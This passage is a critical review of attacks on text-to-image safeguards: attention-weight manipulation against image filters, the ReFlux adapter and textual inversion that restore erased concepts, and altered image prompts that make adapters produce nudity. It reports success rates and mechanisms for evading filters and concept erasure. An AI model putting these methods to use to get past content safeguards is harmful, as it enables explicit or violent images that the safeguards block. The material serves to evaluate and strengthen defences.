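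These are rough estimates. Meng and colleagues measured how much detected nudity disappeared, which is not quite the same as the share of pictures blocked. Pictures from the same prompt also tend to pass or fail together, so four attempts help less than the formula implies. However, a picture with no nudity also passes, and EvilPrompt's definition counts it as a success. The 17.2% that Zhang and colleagues measured shows that far fewer pictures get through unaided when the filter is stricter and the prompts are more explicit, so an attack could add much more under those conditions.

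### Prompts that seldom give unsafe pictures

Zhuang and colleagues say they collected their prompts from 4chan and Lexica, but their data statement links to an older dataset, *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023), which contains prompt sets from both websites. Qu, Shen and colleagues released it with a paper of the same name. Zhang and colleagues count 434 Lexica prompts in the dataset, so some of the 500 used to test EvilPrompt probably came from elsewhere.

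Qu and colleagues had already run their prompts through an unaltered Stable Diffusion v1.4. Only 18.13% of the images from the 4chan prompts were unsafe, compared with 39.27% of those from the Lexica prompts. They had selected the 4chan prompts partly for toxic language, which doesn't always describe something that would make an unsafe image.

When Jin and colleagues had people relabel what appears to be the same set of 4chan prompts, the annotators similarly judged 371 of the 500 safe or irrelevant to image generation. They classed 28 as sexual and none as physical harm or violence, whereas Zhuang and colleagues seem to have counted 100 in each category. If most of those 100 "sexual" prompts don't ask for a sexual picture, the filter would usually flag nothing, regardless of the attention weights.

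By Qu and colleagues' figures, a filter that blocked every unsafe picture and nothing else would still pass about 82% of the pictures generated from 4chan prompts and 61% of those from Lexica prompts, because those pictures are safe. If each prompt produced four independent pictures, at least one would pass for 99.9% of the 4chan prompts and 97.6% of the Lexica prompts. These rates are close to those reported for EvilPrompt, even though they involve no attack.

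Assuming that a prompt's four pictures are independent overstates the pass rates here as well. If each prompt produced either four safe pictures or four unsafe ones, the rates would stay at 82% and 61%. With a perfect filter, the true rates would lie between these figures and the ones calculated by assuming independence. The real filter caught only 52% of unsafe pictures in Qu and colleagues' tests, which raises the expected pass rates. A high pass rate on these prompts is therefore weak evidence that any attack works.

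In preliminary experiments, Zhuang and colleagues found that a more limited version of the intervention succeeded less often. They give no figures, but the difference suggests that changing the attention weights has a real effect, since the two versions should otherwise have succeeded about equally often.

### Less weight, less content

If lowering the attention weights does get some blocked prompts past the filter, the images may pass because they no longer contain the content the filter detects. Several safeguards suppress attention to remove such content.

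*Forget-Me-Not* (2023) presents an erasure method that permanently reduces a model's attention to a concept. The method finds the text vectors that belong to the concept, computes how strongly each region of the picture attends to them, and trains the network to make those attention weights small. After training on Van Gogh's name, for example, the model should rely on it much less. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025), a survey of such methods, treats cross-attention as a natural place to intervene. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (October 2026) introduces another erasure method that works on cross-attention.

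In *Attention Shift*, Garg and Tiwari (2024) reweight attention during generation, on the same version of Stable Diffusion that Zhuang and colleagues attacked. A language model replaces the unsafe words in a prompt with safe ones, and the program then raises the attention weights of the replacements. For direct requests for nudity, the average CLIP score, which measures how well the pictures match the original unsafe request, fell from 29.63 to 25.97. Because the method changes both the words and the weights, this result doesn't show how much the reweighting contributed. Garg and Tiwari also found that when a prompt contains little besides one concept, changing the weight of that word can alter the whole picture.

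EvilPrompt differs from these safeguards mainly in how far it lowers the attention weights. It has to lower them enough that the image passes the filter, while keeping enough of the content the attacker wants. If it lowered them far enough, it would remove that content and act as a safeguard.

The human ratings are the best evidence that the attack doesn't remove the main subject. The sexual pictures scored 8.35 and 7.70 for similarity to their prompts, which would be surprising if the subject were gone. Their maliciousness scores, 6.64 and 6.66, were well below those of the violent pictures. The attack may have toned them down, or the raters may just find nudity less malicious than violence. But Zhuang and colleagues don't separate pictures made with lowered weights from pictures that passed the filter at normal strength, so some of the ratings may be for pictures that the attack never changed.

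### Adding a prompt filter

Zhuang and colleagues also tested the attack with two filters that check the prompt first. Perspective API is an online service that scores text for toxicity. HateCoT has a language model reason step by step about whether a text is hateful, and they ran it with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The share of successful attacks fell from 97.7% to 45.0% with Perspective API, 16.2% with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 5.9% with GPT-4.

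EvilPrompt doesn't change the text, so a prompt filter should miss the same prompts whether or not an attack follows. If the attack works as well on those prompts as on the rest, the share of attacks that still succeed should be the filter's miss rate multiplied by 97.7%.

| Prompt filter | Prompts caught | Prompts missed | Missed × 97.7% | Attacks left, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 54.3% | 45.7% | 44.6% | 45.0% |
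| HateCoT with GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82.8% | 17.2% | 16.8% | 16.2% |
| HateCoT with GPT-4 | 93.0% | 7.0% | 6.8% | 5.9% |

The products are all within one percentage point of the reported figures. The largest gap is with GPT-4, where about nine fewer prompts in 1,000 succeeded than the calculation predicts. These results give no evidence that changing attention weights helps a prompt get past a text filter.

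The prompts also explain the result for Perspective API. When Qu and colleagues scored their sets with the same service, all the 4chan prompts counted as toxic, but only about 1% of the Lexica prompts did. A filter that caught exactly the toxic prompts would catch 50.5% of an equal mixture of the two sets. Zhuang and colleagues, who used their own threshold, measured 54.3%. Most of the attacks that got past Perspective API were probably Lexica prompts, which describe unsafe pictures in language that isn't abusive.

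Zhuang and colleagues instead attribute the surviving attacks to an "inherent visibility gap" in text filters, which can examine the prompt but not how the model later expresses the prompt's meaning through attention. This is true of denoising-time attacks in general, and it would matter a great deal if an attacker started with a harmless prompt and introduced the harmful content during denoising.

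EvilPrompt needs harmful words in the prompt because it works by lowering their weights, so a text filter can detect them. The attacks that got past GPT-4 used prompts it had misjudged, and it would have misjudged them even if no one had interfered with the diffusion model. Zhuang and colleagues are right that text filters are insufficient on their own, but their experiment supports this only because every filter lets some harmful prompts through. Zhang and colleagues found that this also happens without an attack. In their tests, a small text classifier reduced the share of prompts that produced harmful images from 79.0% to 17.0%.

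The paper's other objection to prompt filters is that they are slow and expensive. HateCoT with GPT-4 took 21.5 seconds and about 1.2 US cents per prompt, which would be a burden for a busy service. However, a small classifier in Jin and colleagues' comparison took only 18 milliseconds per prompt. It caught 83.5% of the harmful prompts, slightly more than HateCoT with GPT-3.5-Turbo caught on Zhuang and colleagues' prompts, but it also flagged 14.6% of the harmless ones. Zhuang and colleagues report no test on harmless prompts, so the false-alarm rate that accompanies GPT-4's 93.0% detection rate is unknown.

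### The missing control experiment

A simple control would run the same 1,000 prompts through the same model and filter with the attention weights left alone, and count how many prompts give at least one picture that passes. The difference between this rate and the attack's 97.7% would be the attack's contribution. The unaltered model should get as many attempts as the attack, because EvilPrompt can try again when the filter blocks all four pictures, and some prompts would get through on a second try with new random seeds.

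Researchers could test the sexual prompts further by regenerating the pictures that the filter blocks at normal attention, using the same starting noise but lowered weights. They would mix the two versions together and have people who don't know which is which judge whether each picture is explicit. If the new versions pass the filter and people still call them explicit, the attack works, but if people call them harmless, the filter was right to pass them.

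The experiment on violent content needs a filter that detects violence. Zhang and colleagues tested one, Q16, which reduced the share of prompts that produced bloody images from 67.6% to 18.0%. A rate of 99% would be informative if it were measured against a filter like that.

Testing the claim about prompt filters requires harmless prompts that any text filter would pass. Researchers would generate images from these prompts with and without altered attention and count the harmful images in each group. EvilPrompt would almost certainly fail this test, because a harmless prompt contains no harmful words whose attention it could reduce. To pass, an attack would have to strengthen a concept that the model had suppressed or introduce one by some route other than the text.

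## Restoring suppressed attention in Flux models

ReFlux attacks concept erasure by raising a model's attention to a word that an erasure method has trained the model to ignore, whereas EvilPrompt lowers attention to get pictures past an image filter. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) introduced ReFlux in *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (this is a different Jiang from the one behind PromptTune). They tried it on seven erased versions of Flux.1, which Black Forest Labs released in 2024. These versions produced nudity on 10% to 44% of the test prompts without an attack, and on 72% to 99% with ReFlux. However, Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*, found much smaller gains when they ran the attack themselves.

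### How Flux differs from Stable Diffusion

Like Stable Diffusion, Flux starts from a random latent and denoises it step by step, but it uses a method called flow matching. During training, the mixture of a clean latent $z_0$ and noise $\epsilon$ lies on a straight line between the two:

$$z_s=(1-s)\,z_0+s\,\epsilon$$

Here $s$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). Stable Diffusion's network predicts the noise, while Flux's network predicts the velocity, $\epsilon-z_0$, the rate at which the latent changes as $s$ grows. To generate an image, Flux moves the latent in the opposite direction, from $s=1$ to $s=0$.

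Suppose one number in the latent is 2.0 when clean and the noise is −1.0. Halfway between them, at $s=0.5$, the mixture is 0.5 and the velocity is −3.0. Lowering $s$ to 0.4 gives $0.5-0.1\times(-3.0)=0.8$, which is the mixture at 0.4. A single step would be enough if the predictions were perfect, but Flux takes many steps because they are not.

Flux also replaces the U-Net with a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It puts the vectors for the words and image regions into one list, where each item can use information from every other, so it has no separate cross-attention layers. When Flux generates a picture of a parachute over a lake, the attention weights for a region of sky are divided among "parachute", "over", "lake" and all the other regions. Each word still has its own column of attention weights, and plotting that column over the picture gives a heatmap of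 where the model uses the word.

Flux's word vectors come from T5, a Google language model trained only on text. Flux also uses a CLIP encoder, but only for a coarse summary of the prompt. In one test, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the words of a prompt for a red car on a mountain highway, and Flux still drew the car, the mountains and the road.

Many erasure methods for Stable Diffusion edit the cross-attention weights, so they don't carry over directly to Flux. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2025) developed *EraseAnything*, the first erasure method designed for Flux. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by mostly the same people as ReFlux, compared EraseAnything with adapted versions of older methods on the 4,703 I2P prompts. A detector found 605 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures, 506 after ESD-x and 199 after EraseAnything. UCE reduced the count to 173,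 but it damaged ordinary pictures so much that Jiang and colleagues left it out of their tests.

### Erasure as suppressed attention

Jiang and colleagues' main example is the word "soccer". In the original model, the heatmap for "soccer" is strongest where the soccer content appears in the image. After EraseAnything erases the concept, the prompt still contains the word, but the heatmap is weak and the soccer content is gone. They call this attention localisation because the erasure acts on the attention tied to one word's position in the prompt.

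They found the same fading heatmaps with three other erasure methods (ESD, EAP and AC). EAP protects the neighbouring concepts that erasure would damage most, and AC (Ablating Concepts) trains the model to treat a concept as a more general one, for example Van Gogh's style as painting. From this they concluded that all existing erasure methods for Flux work by suppressing attention.

The heatmap for "soccer" would also fade if an erasure method removed the ball in some other way, because nothing in the picture would match the word. A faded heatmap alone therefore doesn't prove that erasure works by suppressing attention. Fan and colleagues provide better evidence. When they set the attention weights for "soccer" to zero in an unerased model, the concept disappeared, so suppressing attention is enough to remove it. But Flux drew the concept again when they added a few meaningless letters to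 the end of the word.

The conclusion about all methods goes further than the evidence. ConceptPrune, one of the methods that Jiang and colleagues attacked, disables neurons that respond strongly to the concept. These neurons are outside the attention layers, and the published heatmaps don't include ConceptPrune. It also resisted ReFlux best, as we would expect if it relied less on attention.

Heatmaps can also be hard to interpret. According to *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), attention to the erased word stayed concentrated when erasure worked but scattered over irrelevant parts of the picture when it failed. That study measured how widely attention was spread, while Jiang and colleagues measured its strength, so both results can be true. But a change in a heatmap doesn't reliably show that erasure worked unless it is clear which property matters.

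### Why some prompt attacks carry over badly

Ring-A-Bell, the prompt attack that searches for text with a suitable vector, depends on how the text encoder arranges words. It takes pairs of prompts that differ only in one concept and averages the differences between their vectors to get a direction that should represent the concept.

This works well with CLIP. When Jiang and colleagues computed the direction for nudity, the closest words were near-synonyms. With T5, the closest words were "matter", "taking", "according", "leader" and "discipline". CLIP was trained on pictures and captions, so words for things that look alike end up close together. T5 was trained on text alone, and its vector for a word depends heavily on the rest of the sentence. A list of isolated words is therefore a somewhat unfair test of T5, but Ring-A-Bell relies on this word-by-word similarity.

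Ring-A-Bell also did badly in practice. On three of the seven erased models, its prompts produced nudity less often than the original prompts did.

Attacks that adjust a prompt using the model's own predictions are slow on Flux. T5's output for a prompt can contain about 18 times as many numbers as CLIP's, and optimising one prompt takes more than 20 minutes. These attacks can still succeed, with UnlearnDiffAtk reaching 64% to 98% on nudity. Reason2Attack, which has a language model rewrite the prompt, reached 40% to 73% in a reconstruction by Jiang and colleagues. Their general statement that older attacks perform poorly on Flux therefore fits Ring-A-Bell much better than the others.

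The argument about T5 also applies only to some Flux models. Black Forest Labs (2025) replaced T5 in FLUX.2 with a Mistral language model that can also process images, and attacks based on word similarity may work differently against that model.

### Why more attention is not enough

Jiang and colleagues trained the model to raise the attention to "soccer" that erasure had lowered, but the resulting image was incoherent.

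The softmax function explains part of the problem. In the earlier example, one region of sky had a score of 2 for "parachute". Raising only that score gives the following weights.

| Score of "parachute" | Weight of "parachute" | Weight of "lake" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 |

The attention weight approaches 1 but never reaches it. Training that rewards only more attention therefore never finishes, and each further gain requires a larger change in the scores. The model computes these scores with parameters it uses for every word and region, so large changes also disturb the rest of the picture.

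Increasing the weight of "parachute" also reduces the weight of "lake", and if this happened in every region, the water would turn into canopy. In Flux, a region's attention to words and its attention to other regions add up to a fixed total, so the regions would also receive less information from one another, which is probably necessary for a coherent picture.

ReFlux avoids the collapse by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while leaving the original weights unchanged. The adapter takes up less than four megabytes, in a model with 12 billion parameters. Training raises attention to the erased word but penalises extreme attention patterns. It also steers denoising towards the concept and is meant to preserve the rest of the picture. For example, if the erased concept were the colour red, the adapter should make a sports car red again without changing the car's shape or the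 forest lake behind it.

### Results on erased Flux models

Jiang and colleagues used 109 prompts from I2P to test nudity and 235 to test violence. The table shows the percentage of prompts that produced an image flagged by an automatic detector. ESD-1 and ESD-3 are two versions of ESD.

| Erasure method | Nudity, no attack | Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk | Nudity, ReFlux | Violence, no attack | Violence, UnlearnDiffAtk | Violence, ReFlux |
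|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 100 | 100 | 65.5 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| AC | 32.1 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 64.7 | 85.1 | 88.9 |
| ESD-1 | 21.1 | 76.1 | 86.2 | 54.9 | 80.9 | 85.1 |
| ESD-3 | 14.7 | 70.6 | 89.9 | 58.7 | 84.3 | 89.8 |
| EraseAnything | 29.4 | 82.6 | 89.0 | 53.2 | 78.7 | 79.6 |
| EAP | 44.0 | 98.2 | 99.1 | 61.3 | 86.4 | 90.2 |
| ConceptPrune | 10.1 | 64.2 | 72.5 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 72.8 |
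| MACE | 30.3 | 79.8 | 85.3 | 53.6 | 68.1 | 78.7 |

The first row shows that the original model, with nothing erased, produced nudity on 44% of prompts, and that ReFlux raised this to 100%. In the other rows, then, the attack both restores what erasure removed and adds nudity to pictures that wouldn't have contained it before erasure. After ESD-3, for instance, the attacked model produced nudity about twice as often as the original model did without an attack.

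Some of the erasures had hardly worked even before the attack. EAP did not change the nudity rate, so its 99.1% is not evidence that ReFlux recovered anything. AC reduced violence by less than one percentage point. The results for ESD-3 and ConceptPrune are more informative because both had removed most of the nudity beforehand.

ReFlux had the highest rate in every row apart from the tie on unerased nudity, but its lead over UnlearnDiffAtk varied a lot. On nudity, it led by one prompt for EAP, two for AC and 21 for ESD-3. UnlearnDiffAtk may also look stronger than it is, because Jiang and colleagues noticed that its pictures on Flux were often distorted and that the detector still flagged many of them as nude. ReFlux kept pictures much closer to those of the erased model. When attacking nudity erased with EraseAnything, the average CLIP similarity between the pictures before and after the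 attack was 0.86 for ReFlux and 0.55 for UnlearnDiffAtk.

For artistic styles, Jiang and colleagues tested attacks against three erasure methods, using 50 prompts each for Van Gogh and Picasso. They measured how often a classifier that chooses among 129 styles ranked the right artist first and how often it ranked him in the top three, which gives 12 comparisons. ReFlux won seven, tied with P4D in one, and lost the other four to UnlearnDiffAtk.

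| Style and erasure method | Measure | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | ReFlux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, AC | First | 2% | 24% | 20% |
| Van Gogh, ESD | Top three | 2% | 24% | 22% |
| Picasso, AC | First | 0% | 74% | 68% |
| Picasso, ESD | First | 0% | 34% | 30% |

Each of these losses amounts to one to three pictures. A bigger weakness is that ReFlux rarely brought Van Gogh back clearly enough for the classifier to rank him first. This happened in 20% of the pictures after AC, 10% after EraseAnything and 4% after ESD. Jiang and colleagues don't report the original model's rate, but Tae and colleagues found that a similar classifier never ranked either artist first for pictures from unerased Flux. First-place rates are therefore a poor measure of whether a style has returned.

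The last group of tests covered 30 everyday concepts and used CLIP to recognize them in the images. After erasure with EraseAnything, ReFlux raised the recognition rate for objects such as cars, cats and balls from 25.4% to 95.3%, compared with 92.8% for UnlearnDiffAtk. It raised the rate for abstract concepts such as green or smoke from 18.0% to 65.6% (60.1% for UnlearnDiffAtk), and for relationships such as a hug from 40.4% to 68.5% (58.6% for UnlearnDiffAtk).

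Newer erasure methods have not clearly solved the problem. Fan and colleagues' EraseAnything++, the successor to EraseAnything, reduced ReFlux's success rate on nudity from 89.0% to 86.2%, a difference of only three prompts. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) introduces a method that rewards the model for avoiding a concept, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) combines several models, each with one concept erased, into a single adapter. Jiang and colleagues' results predate both papers.

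### A second test with smaller gains

Tae and colleagues ran ReFlux against the same erasure methods on the same Flux model. They used a broad count of nudity, which includes bare armpits, bellies, feet and male chests, and a strict count, which includes only explicit nudity. The table shows by how many percentage points ReFlux raised the nudity rate compared with no attack.

| Erasure method | Jiang and colleagues | Tae and colleagues, broad | Tae and colleagues, strict |
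|---|---|---|---|
| AC | +55.0 | −11.2 | +3.2 |
| ESD | +65.1 and +75.2 | +1.8 | 0 |
| EraseAnything | +59.6 | +16.1 | +7.0 |
| EAP | +55.0 | +16.5 | +21.1 |
| ConceptPrune | +62.4 | +2.8 | −8.4 |
| MACE | +55.0 | −1.4 | 0 |

The other categories show similar gaps. Averaged over the six erasure methods, ReFlux raised the violence rate only from 21.3% to 24.6%. Recognition of everyday objects after EraseAnything fell from 16.0% to 11.1%, whereas Jiang and colleagues found that it rose to 95.3%.

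The counting method explains little of this, since even the broad count gives small gains. It does affect the absolute rates, with unerased Flux producing nudity in about 52% of pictures by the broad count and 20% by the strict one. Jiang and colleagues' 44% is closer to the broad figure, so many of the pictures they counted may have shown nothing explicit.

Tae and colleagues were comparing ReFlux with their own attack, and researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. They may also have run ReFlux differently, since they describe it as training on real pictures of the concept, whereas Jiang and colleagues used pictures generated by a model. The erased models differed too. EAP left nudity at 44% in the first study but at 14% in the second, even by the broad count. UnlearnDiffAtk reached at least 64% in the first study but only 13% to 33% by the broad count in the second,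 so something about the second setup seems to make attacks in general less successful.

Tae and colleagues asked 20 people to compare pictures from both attacks blind, rating how well the erased concept had returned on a scale of 1 to 5. ReFlux averaged 4.52 and their own attack 4.62. These ratings are hard to reconcile with automatic scores that show ReFlux mostly failing, although the study used only 20 sets of pictures, half of them from Stable Diffusion, and left out nudity. ReFlux can clearly restore some erased concepts, but how often it does so on a typical erased model is uncertain, and the 72% to 99% range is not settled.

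### Attention control or retraining?

EvilPrompt leaves the model unchanged, but ReFlux is harder to classify. It trains one adapter for each concept before generating any images, and that adapter works with any prompt that names the concept. Generating an image then takes about half a minute, the same as usual. The adapter raises the attention weights at each denoising step, as a denoising-time attack would. But because the attacker has changed the model, Tae and colleagues class ReFlux with attacks that retrain an erased model.

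The attention part of the training also accounts for only some of the effect. Jiang and colleagues tested the method with parts left out, on 50 celebrities erased with EraseAnything. A recognition model identified the right person 92.4% of the time with the full method and 79.3% without the part that acts on attention. Jiang and colleagues don't give the rate without an attack, so we can't tell exactly how much each part contributes.

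Tae and colleagues' experiments on Stable Diffusion support the same conclusion. To adapt ReFlux to this older model, they had to switch off two of its parts, including one that regulates attention, because these made the model unstable. This left a method closer to ordinary retraining. It still restored Picasso's style after ESD had erased it, raising the share of pictures in which a classifier placed Picasso among the top three artists from 6% to 78%.

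This limits what ReFlux can reveal as a probe. If undoing the suppression of "soccer" were enough to bring the ball back, that would show that the model could still draw one. An adapter trained on pictures of the concept, however, might have restored part of what the model had lost. The adapter is probably too small to have added the whole concept from scratch, but a cleaner test would restore the attention weights directly, without training, and check whether the ball returns.

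## Replacing words with learned vectors or images

The denoising network receives a prompt only as vectors, so an attacker who runs the model can supply different vectors without changing the weights. One method learns a vector for the erased concept from example pictures, and another gives the model a picture alongside the prompt.

### Learning a vector for an erased style

Textual inversion was developed to personalise models such as Stable Diffusion. Given a few photographs of someone's cat, it learns a new "word" for that cat without changing the model. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, turned it into an attack on concept erasure.

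The text encoder begins with a table that holds one vector for each token it knows. Textual inversion adds a row for a made-up placeholder, here written S*, and searches for the vector to put there. To bring back Van Gogh's style, the attacker collects a few of his paintings and uses the prompt "a painting in the style of S*". Like UnlearnDiffAtk, the program reduces the erased model's error in predicting noise $\epsilon$ mixed into a picture. It is looking for

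$$v^*=\arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{erased}}(z_t,t,c(v))\|^2$$

where $c(v)$ is the conditioning that results from putting $v$ in the placeholder's row, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over paintings, noise levels and random draws of noise. UnlearnDiffAtk has to end with real words, while $v$ can be any list of numbers.

A small example shows how such a vector can survive an erasure. Suppose text vectors have three numbers and values have two, the first for "swirling brushstrokes" and the second for "plain painting". Let "Van Gogh" be (1, 0, 0) and "art" be (0, 1, 0). The value matrix before and after a UCE-style edit is

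$$W^{\text{old}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Before the edit, "Van Gogh" gives (1, 0), which is all brushstrokes. Afterwards it gives (0, 1), the same as "art". But the vector (0, 0, 1), which belongs to no word, gives (1, 0) both before and after the edit. Textual inversion searches for vectors like this one. Text vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 numbers, which allows far more such vectors.

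### What the learned vectors brought back

Pham and colleagues attacked seven safeguards from 2023. Five change the model's weights: ESD, UCE, Forget-Me-Not, Ablating Concepts and Selective Amnesia. Selective Amnesia trains the model to draw something else in place of the unwanted concept while protecting weights that matter for other content. The other two, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, steer the model away from the concept during denoising. Ordinary textual inversion failed against these two, so they changed the objective so that the learned vector would also counteract the steering.

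For art styles, 50 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture had the same style as five real works. Pictures from the safeguarded models averaged 1.31 when made from the artist's name and 3.7 when made with a learned vector. The learned vectors even scored higher than the artist's name did in the unedited model, probably because they captured details of the example paintings that the name alone doesn't convey.

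For each object, a classifier labelled 500 pictures. The table shows how often it recognised the object, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a learned vector.

| Object | Unedited model | ESD | UCE | Forget-Me-Not | Selective Amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 96.2% | 0.0 → 94.2% | 1.6 → 94.2% | 2.0 → 93.4% | 22.6 → 78.6% |
| Tench | 79.6% | 0.3 → 59.7% | 0.0 → 20.6% | 0.4 → 60.6% | 10.2 → 16.0% |
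| Church | 79.6% | 0.8 → 87.4% | 10.0 → 82.2% | 0.0 → 0.0% | 56.2 → 65.6% |
| Average of ten objects | 77.9% | 0.2 → 60.1% | 2.9 → 59.4% | 3.9 → 44.6% | 10.6 → 40.3% |

Across all seven safeguards, the average rose from 9.9% to 57.9%. Pham and colleagues' conclusion that their attack can fully circumvent all seven is too strong, because after Forget-Me-Not, the learned vectors never brought back the church or the English springer (a dog breed), and brought back the chain saw in only 0.2% of pictures. Forget-Me-Not may have removed these objects or damaged the model more generally, and we can't tell which from the recognition rate for the erased object.

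A learned vector might also add a concept the model had never learned. Pham and colleagues tested this by training two small models on handwritten digits, with one digit left out of the second model's training data. They also compared concepts common in Stable Diffusion's training data with concepts probably absent from it. In both tests, textual inversion worked much worse for the missing concepts. A strong recovery is therefore good evidence that the model still had the concept, although a weak one could come partly from the example pictures.

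Vectors learned on a model without Van Gogh's style also produced the style in the original model. The small example predicts this, since (0, 0, 1) gives brushstrokes with either matrix.

### Erasure methods that resist

Lu and colleagues later used textual inversion to probe seven erasure methods, including three designed to withstand attacks or remove the concept more thoroughly. The recognition rates below cover only the ten objects they tested, because they evaluated the three art styles by CLIP similarity.

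| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Learned vector | UnlearnDiffAtk | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |

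The erasure methods differ far more when tested with learned vectors than with ordinary prompts. Testing only with prompts can mislead. RECE resisted the prompt attack UnlearnDiffAtk better than Task Vector did, yet a learned vector brought the erased object back in more than half of RECE's pictures. RECE finds and erases particular vectors that revive a concept, but textual inversion apparently finds others.

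The methods that resisted learned vectors did more damage to unrelated concepts. Lu and colleagues don't report how often the unedited model drew unrelated concepts correctly, but it scored 78.0% on the ten objects in another of their tests. If that is a fair baseline, gradient ascent and STEREO lost about 25 percentage points on unrelated concepts and Task Vector lost about 18, while UCE lost only 3. This general damage can't fully explain the resistance. After gradient ascent, the model could still draw unrelated objects about two thirds as reliably as before, but the learned vectors almost never made it draw the erased one.

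A low rate doesn't prove that the concept is gone either. UnlearnDiffAtk did better than learned vectors against gradient ascent and Task Vector, perhaps because it runs a new search for every prompt and can add several words. In some individual cases, a probe that adds extra noise during denoising recovered a concept when both attacks had failed.

### Why a learned vector is not a prompt

An attacker usually can't type a learned vector into a text box, because the box accepts only characters and the encoder looks up their tokens in a fixed table. P4D replaces the vector with that of the nearest real word, which the attacker can type, but this may lose much of the information in the learned vector. To use the learned vector itself, the attacker has to load it into the program that runs the model and assign it a placeholder such as S*. A prompt like "a painting in the style of S*" then uses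 the vector without containing any words that a prompt filter would block.

Learning the vector doesn't always require the erased model. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) learned some vectors on the erased model and others on unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, then used both in the erased model. They tested ESD, UCE and Receler, which includes adversarial prompts in its erasure training. They used ten everyday concepts, such as cats, frogs and ships, and checked with an object detector whether these appeared.

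| Input to the erased model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Vector learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Vector learned on the unedited model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |

The vectors learned on the unedited model worked much less well. That model still responds to the concept's name, so a vector learned there can end up close to the name, where the erasure takes effect. In the small example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both work before the edit, but only (0, 0, 1) works after it. When Weng and colleagues added slight noise to the example pictures before learning, the rates rose to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE but hardly changed for Receler. They think the noise shifts the learned vector's meaning, which makes it harder to suppress.

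All these rates are higher than they would be under Lu and colleagues' test, which counted a success only when the erased object was the classifier's top prediction. Here a detector only has to find the object somewhere in the picture, which may be why ordinary prompts already succeeded 15% to 27% of the time.

### How a model takes in a picture

Many image generators accept a picture as well as a prompt. An image-prompt adapter, such as the widely used IP-Adapter, lets a user supply a painting and ask for something new in its style. An image encoder, usually from CLIP, turns the painting into vectors. Extra cross-attention layers compute keys $K'$ and values $V'$ from these vectors, and the model adds the result to the output for the text:

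$$\text{output}=\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K',V')$$

The user sets the weight $\lambda$ on the image's contribution. Suppose the prompt mentions only a lake, and the text contributes (1, 6) to one region, where the first number stands for parachute canopy and the second for water. If a picture of a parachute contributes (8, 0), the output is (3, 6) at $\lambda=0.25$ and (9, 6) at $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=1$, the region is mostly canopy even though the prompt doesn't mention a parachute.

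An inpainting model redraws an area of a picture that the user marks. It encodes the rest of the picture as a latent, which the denoising network receives with the noisy latent at each step, so the network can match the new part to its surroundings. In image-to-image generation, the program adds noise to the latent of the user's picture and denoises from there, instead of starting from pure noise.

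None of this information passes through the prompt. A service could also check the uploaded picture, but small changes to its pixels can greatly alter what a neural network extracts from it, even though the picture still looks harmless to people.

### Attacks through image-prompt adapters

*Mind the Trojan Horse* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2025) describes an attacker who never uses the target service. The attacker posts altered pictures online, and other people, unaware of the changes, download and use them as image prompts. When the service returns explicit pictures, these users blame the company. The attack slightly changes a harmless picture so that the image encoder represents it much like an explicit one. The attacker needs a copy of that encoder, which is often public, but not of the diffusion model.

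Chen and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and adapter on three tasks. For text-to-image generation, they combined 20 paintings with 50 prompts on each of five models. The table shows how often a detector found nudity, as a range across the five models. The last column gives the rates when the image prompt was openly explicit.

| Adapter weight | Unaltered painting | Altered painting | Explicit picture |
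|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.3–1.4% | 2.2–20.5% | 5.6–22.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.2–0.6% | 22.4–76.0% | 65.6–90.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.1–0.9% | 57.3–83.1% | 95.2–100% |
| 1.00 | 0.0–2.0% | 54.1–81.4% | 98.8–100% |

The unaltered paintings serve as a control, which the EvilPrompt study lacked. They almost never led to nudity, so the attack accounts for nearly all of the increase. The adapter weight, which the innocent user chooses, also matters a lot. The attack also worked in a virtual fitting room, where altered pictures of clothes raised the nudity rate from 0.2% to 56.2%. However, Chen and colleagues assumed that the altered pictures reach the service without loss of quality. Many websites compress uploaded pictures, which could weaken the attack.

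A filter could catch many of these altered paintings, because with most of the adapters, the encoder's vectors for them were clearly closer to its vector for the word "nudity" than those for unaltered paintings were. But refusing the request leaves an innocent user without the picture they wanted. Chen and colleagues preferred to retrain the image encoder to ignore small pixel changes. This reduced nudity about as well as ESD-u did and made the output more faithful to the painting the user could see.

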